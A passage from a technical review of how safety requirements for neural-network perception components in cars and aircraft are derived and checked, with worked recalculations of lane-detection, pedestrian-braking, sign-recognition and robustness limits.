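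Shahbeigi and colleagues assigned a little under half of the vehicle's accepted risk to the perception component. They based this division on *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving* (Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues, 2023).

### How to write the component requirement

A conventional requirement for the lane detector might read: when lane markings are visible, the detector shall output their positions to the tracker. Shahbeigi and colleagues reject this form because no network does so every time, and the sentence gives no limit on how often it may fail. They use a template with eight fields instead:

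[context] [condition] [metric] SHALL [relation] [acceptance criterion] [input number] [probability of failure] [confidence]

The right-hand column below fills in the template for the lane detector as an illustration, using the case study's values where it has them.

| Field | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the operational design domain where the requirement applies | US highway in sunshine |
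| Condition | What must be true before the requirement applies | A lane marking is visible |
| Metric | A measurable quantity linked to the output | Lateral error in the marking's position |
| Relation | How the metric compares with the limit | Does not exceed |
| Acceptance criterion | The limit itself | 0.66 m |
| Input number | The number of inputs over which to judge the metric | For more than 143 consecutive frames |
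| Probability of failure | How likely a violation may be | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Confidence | How firmly the requirement must hold, given the uncertainty | At least 90% |

The input number is the most useful addition. A single bad frame hardly moves the car, so a requirement for every frame would be too strict, while an average over all frames would ignore sustained errors. The confidence field still needs work, and Shahbeigi and colleagues plan to develop it later. They describe it partly as uncertainty about the requirement and partly as the share of time for which the condition must hold. On the second reading, a value of "90%" would mean that the limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ did not apply for a tenth of the driving time.

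The context field replaces separate robustness requirements. The team starts with one partial operational domain, such as sunny weather, writes the performance requirements for it, and then adds others, such as rain, until the partial domains together cover the full operational design domain. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) also pairs performance requirements with the conditions in which they must hold. The team can leave out attributes that do not affect the model. For lane detection, for example, road surface quality matters but air temperature may not. The team must record what it left out so that a reviewer can check the combined partial domains against the full domain.

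The case study has four component requirements. The first limits the position error, as in the illustration. The second concerns false markings and uses a threshold of 30 cm, so that debris and scraps of worn paint do not count as lane markings. The third requires the detector to find real markings reliably. The fourth requires fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection. The count includes both frames with a missed marking and frames where the road has no marking, because the tracker must extrapolate in either case.

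Shahbeigi and colleagues also rate missed markings, markings detected where none exist and false markings close to the car as more dangerous than false markings further away. The accuracy limit for the model does not reflect this difference, since it counts every error equally.

### Errors that last for many frames

The model requirements must keep the chance of 143 wrong frames in a row below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The simplest calculation treats each frame as independent. If the model gets a share *p* of frames wrong, the chance of 143 wrong frames is *p*¹⁴³. Setting this equal to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ gives *p* = 0.86. A network that is wrong in 86% of frames would pass, so this limit is far too lenient for a car steering itself at 112 km/h. For 94 frames, the limit is 0.80.

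Failures in successive frames are not independent. At 100 frames per second the car moves 31 cm between frames, so a network that misses a worn marking in one frame will probably miss it in the next. To account for this, Shahbeigi and colleagues use what they call a conservative exponential growth model. The failure probability starts at *p* and grows by a factor of 1.05 with each frame, and the cumulative probability over 143 frames must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. This requires *p* to be below 0.027, or an accuracy of at least 0.973.

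They do not print the formula, but a product of 143 probabilities reproduces the result, if each is 1.05 times the one before:

*p* × 1.05*p* × 1.05²*p* × … × 1.05¹⁴²*p* = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

The solution is *p* = 0.027. The factors are probabilities and can't exceed 1, but with these values they do from the 76th frame onwards, and the last is about 27. If the factors are capped at 1, *p* rises to 0.243, and the required accuracy falls from 0.973 to 0.757.

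The growth model also starts too low. With *p* at 0.027, it puts the chance of a second wrong frame after a first at 0.028, so at the beginning of an error the frames are still almost independent. A more realistic model gives a wrong frame a fixed chance *r* of being followed by another wrong frame. The chance that 143 particular frames in a row are all wrong is then

*p* × *r*¹⁴²

and an error lasts 1/(1 − *r*) frames on average. The next table applies this to a model with the accuracy that Shahbeigi and colleagues adopted, 0.889, which means that *p* is 0.111 in every row.

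| Chance *r* that an error continues | Average length of an error | Chance that 143 frames in a row are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.111 (independent frames) | About 1 frame | 3 × 10⁻¹³⁷ |
| 0.80 | 5 frames, or 0.05 s | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.95 | 20 frames, or 0.2 s | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.99 | 100 frames, or 1 s | 0.03 |

The accuracy is the same throughout, but the result changes by more than 130 orders of magnitude. To meet the limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ at this accuracy, errors must last less than about 8 frames on average, or 2.5 m of road. A bridge's shadow can easily be longer. If errors lasted 0.2 seconds, the model would exceed the limit by a factor of more than 100,000. An accuracy of 0.973 would reduce this excess only about fourfold.

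So an accuracy limit alone is not enough for this hazard. The team also needs a limit on how long errors last, and has to measure it on continuous video because a test set of separate images contains no information about *r*.

### Other weak links in the chain

The perception limit is a rate per hour, while the limit for the model is a probability per sequence of frames. An hour at 100 frames per second contains 360,000 frames, or about 2,500 sequences of 143. If each sequence may fail with a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, failures can occur at about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, some 300 times the 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ that the perception requirement allows. Shahbeigi and colleagues do not give a conversion. They may have taken 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ as the lane detector's hourly share of the perception limit and applied it to a sequence without changing the unit. Correcting the unit would lower the allowed share of wrong frames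 only from 0.86 to 0.82 if frames are independent, but by the full factor of 2,500 if errors persist.

Shahbeigi and colleagues calculated a minimum accuracy of 0.973 but adopted 0.889, which permits about four times as many wrong frames. They say they balanced the calculated value against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results", and they describe 0.889 as a practical lower bound.

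The argument from mitigations is legitimate in principle. For example, the network need not be perfect, because the tracker can bridge short gaps. But the team should then state how many errors the tracker catches, make that number a requirement for the tracker, and recalculate. The argument from validation results is weaker, because a limit that the team lowers to match its model's results no longer follows from the hazard.

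The recall and precision limits do not enforce the stricter 2.7% error rate from which Shahbeigi and colleagues say they derived both limits. On a highway, almost every image shows a marking. If all of them do, a model that just meets a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995 gets about 9.4% of its inputs wrong, more than three times that rate, yet still satisfies the accuracy limit of 0.889.

The last model requirement limits the average squared error of correct detections to less than 0.66 m. It uses a squared error to penalise large deviations, and 0.66 to match the perception requirement. However, squared errors are measured in m², not m, and an average of 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 m. If the limit applies to each image, a detection that places both markings 0.8 m too far to the left would pass with a squared error of 0.64 m², even though the estimated lane centre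 would also be 0.8 m off.

Averaging over many images is even worse. Suppose that out of 1,000 frames, 850 are perfect and 150 in a row are wrong by 2 m. The average squared error is 0.6 m², so the model passes even though it has violated the perception requirement. Converting the units correctly would not solve this, because enough good frames can keep any average low despite a long error. The developers could have kept the form of the component requirement, which was already right because it set a maximum error and a maximum number of frames. *LSM* (2024), a safety score for lane detectors, similarly counts a lateral deviation only if it continues for a minimum distance.

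### An aircraft emergency brake

Civil aviation has more experience with numerical safety targets. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives limits for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. A neural network detects the sign in images from a forward-facing camera, and a simple rule confirms the sign if the network has detected it in enough images.

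The pilots remain the main protection, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier fault tree analysis of the system allocated 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Assuming four-hour flights with two signs each, Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

The number of images follows from the aircraft's speed and stopping distance. The aircraft needs about 66 m to stop from its top taxiing speed of 15.4 m/s, with a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². The camera must detect the sign from at most 85 m away, which leaves 19 m, or 1.2 seconds. The network processes 12 images in that time.

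Pai requires the system to confirm a sign if at least 6 of the 12 images contain a detection. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of this is

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, *i*) · *p*ⁱ · (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ corresponds to *p* = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁵ and leaves a margin of four. In test, the network must therefore have a recall of at least 0.9.

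A reader can reproduce every step of this derivation, including the choice of formula. The earlier analysis used the Poisson distribution instead and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 with 5 detections out of 12. Under Pai's formula, those values would give twice the permitted failure rate.

Independence is still a problem, because the 12 images show the same sign within 1.2 seconds. Suppose glare affects 1% of approaches, and the network misses 90% of images in those approaches and about 9% in the rest. Its overall miss rate is 10%, as required. But the system would miss nearly every sign in glare, which is about 1% of all signs and 50 times the limit.

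Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. He replies that the assumption of independence serves only to set the requirements, that random behaviour lies between the best and the worst systematic behaviour, and that engineers must verify the system with real, correlated image sequences. The second point does not help much, since a network whose systematic behaviour is worse than random would still meet the limit per image. The third point does help, because Pai keeps the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation as a separate requirement, so a test on recorded approaches would expose the network that fails in glare. Developers can then use the limit of 0.1 per image as a design target without relying on it as proof.

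Carmakers could copy this arrangement but not its numbers, because a lane-centring system that steers by itself has no comparable pilot to fall back on and its target is far lower. Pai also leaves out false alarms, and says the requirements are too optimistic until he adds them.

### Whether an hourly rate suits a learned model

Aviation, like ISO 26262, has traditionally set failure rates only for hardware, but Pai expects regulators to demand numerical targets for learned components. A trained network's errors are systematic, which raises the question of what a failure rate could mean for it.

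Pai attributes the randomness to the inputs and defines the network's failure probability as the total probability of encountering, in operation, an input that the network gets wrong. This definition is sound, but the result depends on both the network and its surroundings. If the car moves to a region with more rain, the failure rate changes even though the network does not. A bolt also wears faster in some climates, but a network can go from almost no errors to constant errors when the light changes.

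A fleet average can also hide an intolerable risk for one person. Suppose a network fails to detect the lane markings at one tunnel exit whenever the sun is low. This might add very little to the hourly rate across a million cars, but a commuter who drives through the tunnel every evening would experience it for weeks.

Shahbeigi and colleagues have a separate rule for such cases. Developers must eliminate systematic failures, which persist until someone fixes them, and must repeat the safety process after any reproducible failure in validation. Taken literally, this would rule out every neural network, because all its errors are reproducible. The rule becomes workable if it covers only failures that last long enough to break the perception requirement, such as 143 frames of wrong lane position at the tunnel exit.

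An hourly rate is reasonable for the vehicle because society counts accidents over time. For the component, a probability of failure per encounter is better, such as per pedestrian, per sign or per stretch of worn marking. The number of encounters per hour converts between the two, and the team can update it when the car enters a new market without changing the component's limit. In either case, a known, repeatable failure that could cause harm needs its own assessment, however little it adds to the average.

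### Signs of a bad derivation

Reviewers can find many faults in a derivation with a calculator. The following signs should make them suspicious.

- The result depends on a number that nobody measured. In the York growth model, a factor of 1.04 instead of 1.05 would lower the required accuracy from 0.973 to 0.947, and 1.06 would raise it to 0.986. A factor of about 1.03 would give the adopted 0.889. Without video data to support the factor, three decimal places mean little.
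- The assumptions change between steps. Shahbeigi and colleagues limit the share of frames without a detection to 0.798, which is the result for 94 independent frames. They then combine it with the 0.027 from the growth model, which exists because frames are not independent.
- Two limits contradict each other. Pai adds a requirement that the share of missed images in a set of 12 shall not exceed 0.187, which permits only two misses, while the confirmation rule tolerates six. A network that meets the limit of 0.1 per image would break the extra requirement in about one approach in nine, even with independent images.
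- The unit changes without a conversion, for example from hours to sequences, or from metres to square metres.
- The final value is looser than the calculated one, and no other component has taken on the difference.
- A reviewer can invent a series of outputs that meets every limit for the model and still causes the hazard. If this takes only a few minutes, as with the 150 bad frames above, the limits are not sufficient.

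## Writing performance and robustness requirements on the outputs

A tester can check a black-box requirement from the model's inputs and outputs alone, so the requirement stays valid if developers replace the network. Choosing the measure is the difficult part, because a detector can meet a strict limit on an average score and still miss the pedestrians directly in front of the car.

Teams write such requirements in several forms. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components* (Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2023) compares natural language, user stories, use cases, diagrams, formal notation and the use of data as the requirement, and proposes a new table format. Whatever the form, a tester has to know which objects count, when a detection is correct and how to add up the errors. A requirement such as "The detector shall find 95% of pedestrians"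 does not specify any of these.

### From boxes to average precision

In a labelled test image, a box marks the true position of each pedestrian. The detector returns boxes of its own, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. To decide whether a predicted box matches a true one, testers compute the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one box covers

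Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the predicted box were 15 pixels off, the IoU would be about 0.45. Testers often require at least 0.5, so they would accept the first box and reject the second.

An accepted box is a true positive (TP). A rejected box is a false positive (FP), even if it was rejected only because it fits a real pedestrian badly. A pedestrian without an accepted box is a false negative (FN). A true negative would be a place with no pedestrian where the detector drew no box, but nobody can count such places in an image. Testers therefore use precision, TP/(TP + FP), and recall, TP/(TP + FN), which don't require counting true negatives.

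Both values depend on the confidence score above which the system accepts a box. A lower threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision. Average precision (AP) combines the results for all thresholds. Testers sort the boxes by confidence, add them one at a time and compute

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) · Pₙ

where Rₙ and Pₙ are the recall and precision after *n* boxes. A perfect detector scores 1.

Average precision gives every pedestrian the same weight. The table compares two hypothetical detectors on 1,000 pedestrians, 100 of whom are so close that the car must brake immediately. Neither detector produces false positives, so average precision equals recall.

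| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Distant pedestrians found, of 900 | 890 | 810 |
| Near pedestrians found, of 100 | 70 | 99 |
| Average precision | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Near pedestrians missed | 30 | 1 |

Detector A has the better score but misses 30 times as many of the people the car is about to hit.

### The requirements of SMIRK

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) contains a complete set of output requirements with test results. SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. Its operational design domain is deliberately easy, limited to a country road in clear daylight with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar reports an object less than 4 seconds from a collision, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second network, the out-of-distribution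 check, rejects objects that look unlike the training data.

The hazard analysis found two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian may die, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes for something else ("ghost braking"), the result can also be fatal, and the driver cannot prevent it. The component must therefore identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports less than 4 seconds to a collision, and reject objects that do not resemble the training data. Borg and colleagues took the 4 seconds from an earlier system and confirmed it using braking distances. At 70 km/h the car covers 78 m in that time, which is consistent with the 80 m used in most of the limits below.

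Most of these limits are adapted from Gauerhof and colleagues' system for detecting pedestrians at crossings, and the others from AMLAS and earlier work by Henriksson's group, so none was derived from an accepted level of risk for the vehicle. Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 simulated images showing a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, none of whom appeared in the development data.

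| Measure | Limit | Reason for the limit | Detector alone | With out-of-distribution check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | Example in AMLAS, confirmed in trials | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | Henriksson's group | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | Henriksson's group; a rate per image needs no true negatives | 0.21% | 0.015% |
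| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | Gauerhof and colleagues | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| Position error, within 80 m | At most 50 cm | Gauerhof and colleagues | Largest 12.8 cm | — |
| Speed | At least 10 images per second | Faster processing would hardly shorten the braking distance | — | Slowest image took 52 ms |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but for the five-image sequences this depends on which limit applies. The written requirement allows at most 1% of sequences to be bad, while the results table uses a limit of 3%. The complete component has 2.3% bad sequences, so it meets only the 3% limit.

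The first measure is also flawed because it divides the number of correct detections by the total number of images, including those without a pedestrian. A perfect detector would have scored only 96.3% on this test set, and would have failed the requirement if more than 7% of the images had been empty. Dividing by the number of pedestrians would have avoided the problem.

The low rate of false positives does not carry over to real roads, because the simulator contained only objects that someone had put there, and the only ones other than pedestrians were simple shapes such as cubes and pyramids. Many of the false positives were poorly fitted bounding boxes around a distant child, and braking for that child would have been correct. Borg and colleagues therefore use "ghost braking" only for incorrect braking by the whole system.

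In system tests, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 m and 20 m from the car. SMIRK never braked for the simple shapes.

### Counting the errors that matter

One correction to an average score is to count only objects that affect braking or steering. For near pedestrians the measure is

near recall = TP within 50 m / (TP + FN within 50 m)

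When Borg and colleagues added the out-of-distribution check to SMIRK, missed pedestrians within 50 m rose from 165 to 2,927, and recall in that range fell from 99.8% to 96.6%. Average precision within 80 m fell only from 0.995 to 0.988. The check caused no additional misses between 50 m and 80 m.

Misses rose from 54 to 2,600 for the construction worker, but only from 74 to 87 for the businesswoman. The development data contained no construction workers, so the second network probably rejected them as unfamiliar. Within 80 m, the complete component missed the worker in about 2,600 images and the child in 294, although Borg and colleagues describe children as the most troublesome group. Four of the 25 system tests included the worker and all four went well, so only the image counts show this weakness.

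A fixed distance is a crude way to select objects, because it includes a person walking away across a field and may leave out a cyclist who is approaching fast. A better rule includes every object that could enter the car's path before the car can stop. The team should apply the rule to where the object could go, because a child on the pavement could run into the lane.

Another correction is to count consecutive misses. SMIRK's measure is

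bad sequences = five-image sequences with at least two misses / all five-image sequences

The detector alone missed the pedestrian in 0.14% of images. If these misses were independent, about 0.002% of sequences would be bad. The measured rate was 0.13%, about 70 times higher, which confirms that errors come in clusters. Even the strict 1% limit could allow a detector that missed one pedestrian in 100 from first sight to impact and found all the others, because only about 1% of sequences would be bad. The team should therefore also limit the longest run of misses for any one pedestrian, as the York requirements do for lane markings.

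Occluded objects need their own limit because they are rare in most test sets. SMIRK's test set had 1,031 images in which the pedestrian touched the edge of the picture, about 0.5% of the total. Recall for these images was 84% with the detector alone and 78% with the out-of-distribution check added. The detector alone missed 165 of these pedestrians, the same number it missed within 50 m, so the misses within 50 m were probably all at the edge of the picture. If the 7% limit on misses had applied to this group alone, SMIRK would have failed it by a wide margin. The test set had no pedestrians half hidden behind parked cars, because the operational design domain has no parked cars.

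### Rating traffic-sign confusions

A sign classifier assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, and some errors are much worse than others. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) includes a stop sign that a network reads as a 45 km/h speed limit. A car that relied on that answer might drive straight into a junction, whereas confusing two warning signs may do little harm. The risk also depends on the situation. Shahbeigi and Hawkins point out that missing a speed limit sign is less risky on an empty highway than on a busy one.

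A simple way to include the consequences is a weighted error:

weighted error = Σ w(a, b) · n(a, b) / N

Here n(a, b) is the number of signs of class *a* that the classifier assigns to class *b*, w(a, b) is the weight of that confusion, and N is the number of signs. Suppose a severe confusion has weight 100 and a mild one weight 1. On 1,000 signs, a classifier with 5 severe and 15 mild errors scores 0.515. One with 1 severe and 39 mild errors scores 0.139, although it makes twice as many errors.

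The weights are judgements, and a large enough drop in mild errors can offset an additional severe one. Limiting the number of severe errors as well is therefore safer. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) evaluates a system of three voting networks by its accuracy, a safety score and the number of high-severity errors. Giving lower-risk networks more influence on the vote improved accuracy and reduced severe errors.

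Some confusions are also much more likely than others. *On Safety Assurance Case for Deep Learning Based Image Classification* (Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg) therefore rates every possible confusion by how vulnerable the classifier is to it and how severe it would be. The two ratings together give a risk score, and confusions with a higher score need stronger evidence in the assurance argument.

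At first they judged vulnerability by the shape and colours of the signs. But a network may not rely on the features that people notice, so in *Deep Learning Classifiers for Automated Driving* (2021) they measured similarity from the trained network's raw scores. For each class they collected the scores for its training images and fitted a normal distribution to them. The vulnerability to confusing classes *a* and *b* is

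v(a, b) = 1 − d(a, b) / d_max

where d_max is the largest distance between any two classes, and the distance between *a* and *b* is

d(a, b) = ⅛ (μ_a − μ_b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_a − μ_b) + ½ ln( |Σ| / √(|Σ_a| |Σ_b|) )

Here μ_a and μ_b are the average scores of the two classes, Σ_a and Σ_b describe how their scores spread, and Σ is the mean of Σ_a and Σ_b. If the two classes' scores overlap, the distance is small and v is close to 1.

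Agarwal and colleagues applied this to a network for 43 German traffic signs, which can be confused with one another in 1,806 ways. They rated the top quarter of the values as high vulnerability, the bottom quarter as low and the rest as moderate. The network misread 388 of 10,000 test images. They also added networks that checked the sign's shape, colour and type, and withheld the answer if these disagreed with the main network.

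| Vulnerability | Share of possible confusions | Errors in the test | Errors withheld by the further networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 1 | 1 (100%) |
| Moderate | 50% | 103 | 97 (94%) |
| High | 25% | 284 | 225 (79%) |

The rating predicted the errors well without using any test images. Almost three quarters of the errors fell in the top quarter by rating, and these were also the hardest to catch. With the additional networks, the error rate among the answers the system still gave fell from 3.88% to 0.69%, but the system also withheld 238 correct answers.

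The rating can't serve as a pass mark, because a quarter of all confusions are rated high however good the network is. It also gives both directions of a confusion the same value, although their harms differ. Reading a stop sign as a speed limit can cause a crash at a junction, while reading a speed limit as a stop sign can cause a rear-end collision. The severity rating therefore has to cover each direction separately. A team can then use the combined score to decide which confusions need their own numerical limits.

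### Calibrated confidence

Other parts of the car often rely on the detector's confidence. The geofence module described above, for instance, must alert the driver when its score falls below 0.80. This threshold has a clear meaning only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of answers scored 0.80 are correct.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the detections into groups with similar confidence and compute

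ECE = Σ (n_k / N) · | accuracy_k − confidence_k |

where n_k is the number of detections in group *k*, N is the total, and the other two values are averages for the group. Suppose 800 detections have an average confidence of 0.95 and 95% of them are correct, while another 200 have an average confidence of 0.60 and only 40% are correct. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04. This looks small, although the scores in the second group are badly wrong. A requirement should therefore limit the error in each group as well as the average, and do so separately for near objects. It also needs a recall limit beside it, because a pedestrian whom the detector missed has no score to check.

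SMIRK has no calibration requirement. Its developers chose a confidence threshold of 0.448 because it gave 0.1% false positives per image on their validation images. At the same threshold, the detector alone gave 0.42% on the internal test data and 0.21% on the final test data, which contained shapes it had not seen in training. Because the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold can change between data sets, teams need to recheck it on each new one.

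### What robustness means

Shahbeigi and Hawkins note that robustness still lacks a formal definition. One narrower property, local robustness, does have one. A classifier *f* is locally robust at an image *x* if

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is often the largest change in any single pixel. If ε is 2 out of 255 brightness levels, no combination of changes of up to 2 levels per pixel may alter the answer. A detector could be required to still find the same objects with an IoU of at least 0.5.

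This definition is precise, but it covers only one image at a time, and a classifier that misclassifies *x* may still satisfy it. It also covers only very small changes. A cloud that darkens every pixel by 20 levels is far outside the limit, although a driver would hardly notice it.

Local robustness is most useful against adversarial perturbations, which are changes that someone has computed to mislead the network. The attacker looks for the worst change within the limit, so the requirement has to hold for all of them. Rain, blur and sensor noise do not look for weaknesses, so for these a team can require a rate instead:

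P( f(T(x, c)) is correct ) ≥ 1 − δ

A robustness requirement can set a permitted error rate, δ, for inputs altered by a change T, such as blur, whose strength *c* varies as it does on the road. A network can pass this test on nearly every random pattern of noise and still fail on a pattern computed to cause an error. Borg and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 explicitly excludes attacks, so a team should keep adversarial requirements with its cybersecurity work.

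In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2024), leaves of various species, sizes and angles often made a network misread street signs. An attacker could stick a leaf to a sign, but a leaf could also fall there from a nearby tree. If signs in the operational design domain stand under trees, leaves belong in the ordinary robustness requirement. The team would still need to measure its own error rate for leaves in random positions, because an attacker can choose the most harmful position.

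Agarwal and colleagues also tested their sign classifier on altered images. It made 388 errors on the original images, 415 with changed contrast, 565 with blur, 704 with added brightness and 788 with noise. Between 72% and 76% of the errors were still in the high-vulnerability group, so a team testing altered images can reasonably start with the dangerous confusions it found in clean ones.

Other robustness requirements concern the scene rather than the image. SMIRK must identify pedestrians in all situations within its operational design domain and irrespective of upright pose, size and appearance, but these four requirements contain no numerical limits. The partial operational domains of Shahbeigi and colleagues, described above, could supply them, because each domain has its own performance limits. Engineers arrange the domains in a tree, and if they discover a new attribute that affects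 the model, they add it and update the requirements. For SMIRK, "irrespective of appearance" would become a 7% limit on misses for construction workers, another limit for children, and so on. Shahbeigi and colleagues have not yet tested this structure on a trained model.

### Human performance as the limit

A requirement for blur or frost must state how much of it the model should tolerate. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay et al., 2022) proposes that if a change does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the model's.

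They needed a common scale, because the same setting can have opposite effects. Brightening a dark photograph makes a car easier to see, while brightening a pale one makes it harder. They therefore measured the visual change Δv with two existing measures of image quality. Δv is 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the image. Otherwise it is

Δv = 1 − VIF

where VIF, visual information fidelity, is 1 for an image as good as the original and falls towards 0 as the image gets worse.

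Hu and colleagues started with 50 image changes from two software libraries. Using a checklist of computer vision hazards, they identified 45 that could cause danger and chose eight of these for the experiment. About 2,000 people recruited online saw photographs for 0.2 seconds each and decided whether there was a car in them. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. For each type of change, five people judged each of 1,000 altered photographs and each of the originals, which gave 80,000 answers in total.

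Hu and colleagues then looked for the Δv at which people's performance became significantly worse. They did this separately for accuracy and consistency, meaning how often people gave the same answer for the altered photograph as for the original.

| Image change | Limit for accuracy | Limit for consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
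| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift in red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Random colour change | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For brightness, the paper's worked example uses 0.8 and 0.86 instead. The gap for contrast can be large because people can change their answers in both directions, so new mistakes and corrections cancel out in the accuracy.

The model must be at least as accurate on images altered within the accuracy limit as on the originals. For images altered within the consistency limit, its answers must agree with its answers on the originals at least as often as they do for the least altered images. Testers can check consistency without labels, so it is easy to test on new recordings.

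Hu and colleagues tested ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on noisy images. Its accuracy fell by 0.45 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.61. A model passed only if the upper end of the 95% confidence range for its loss in accuracy was zero or below. For ResNet50 it was 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 = 1.45 points, so the model failed. With this standard error, a model would have to score a full percentage point better on noisy images than on clean ones to pass. A model with no true loss would fail 95% of the time, however many images the testers used. A practical requirement therefore needs a tolerance. With a tolerance of 2 points, ResNet50 would pass.

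Accuracy is averaged over mild and strong image changes, so the average can stay within the tolerance even if accuracy falls sharply under strong changes. If accuracy fell by 20 points on a tenth of the images and stayed the same on the rest, the average would fall by only 2 points. The team should set separate tolerances for mild, moderate and strong changes.

### Whether human vision is the right yardstick

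Basing the limits on human performance gives a team a justification that the public can understand. Road signs, lane markings and brake lights are designed for human eyes, and a car that fails to detect what any driver would have seen is hard to defend after a crash. The approach also covers much larger changes than local robustness does. Hu and colleagues found failures under these larger changes that existing test methods missed, and showed on 13 trained classifiers that the requirements are practical to apply.

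But these limits apply only to the experiment that produced them. They stayed the same when Hu and colleagues drew random subsets of their photographs, but the accuracy limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61 with a different collection of much smaller images. A team building a system to detect pedestrians at 80 m would have to run its own experiment with its own camera. It should also reconsider the 0.2-second viewing time, which Hu and colleagues chose to make the comparison with machines fair. A driver watches a pedestrian for longer and sees them move, so drivers may well tolerate stronger changes than the table suggests.

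A relative requirement also sets no minimum for the model's initial performance. In one of the paper's illustrations, ResNet50 recognises one car in three, both before and after a change in brightness, and still meets the accuracy requirement. The team must therefore combine the relative requirement with an absolute limit, such as a minimum near recall.

The most serious objection to requiring only human-level perception is that people do not see well enough. Drivers overlook pedestrians in dark clothing at night, and a model that failed on the same images would satisfy the requirement. A manufacturer that has promised a vehicle safer than the average driver can't excuse those failures, particularly when radar or an infrared camera could prevent them. Human performance is therefore best used as a minimum. The model has to handle everything that people can see, and the risk accepted for the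 vehicle determines how much the system has to detect beyond that.

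## Writing requirements on the inside of the model

A detector can meet every limit on its outputs and still depend on something other than the object it detects. Suppose 960 of the 1,000 pedestrians in a test set are on zebra crossings, because the recordings come from a busy town centre. A network that has mostly learned to respond to the stripes finds 99% of the pedestrians on crossings but only 40% of the others. Its recall on the test set is 96.6%, which would pass most limits. On roads where only half of the pedestrians are on a crossing, its recall falls to 69.5%.

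More images from the same town centre would not expose the problem, because they would contain the same stripes. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) warns that the problem can arise when a class of object appears only in similar surroundings in the training and validation data. In one of the paper's street images, the network detected a person in front of a red car, but many of the regions that mattered for the detection were in the wrong place.

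A team that suspects a pedestrian detector relies on crossing stripes can set a separate recall limit for pedestrians away from crossings. White-box measures, which use the model's internal activations, weights or structure, may reveal cues that nobody suspected. *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020) claims that the range of possible images is so complex that a safety argument also needs evidence of a sensible internal structure. For example, a network that classifies speed-limit signs must be able to detect digits and tell them apart.

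A team can set a numerical limit on almost any white-box measure, but it is difficult to show that a model that meets the limit is safer than one that does not.

### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons, the simple units in its layers, that become active at least once during testing:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds *t* for at least one test image / all neurons

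*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the test inputs activate, as an alternative to code coverage. A single image can bring code coverage close to 100%, but in most of the systems tested, one random input activated less than 10% of the neurons. In the paper's example, a network of eight neurons distinguishes cars from faces. A picture of a red car activates five of them, so neuron coverage is 5/8, or 0.625. A second picture that activated two of the other three would raise it to 7/8.

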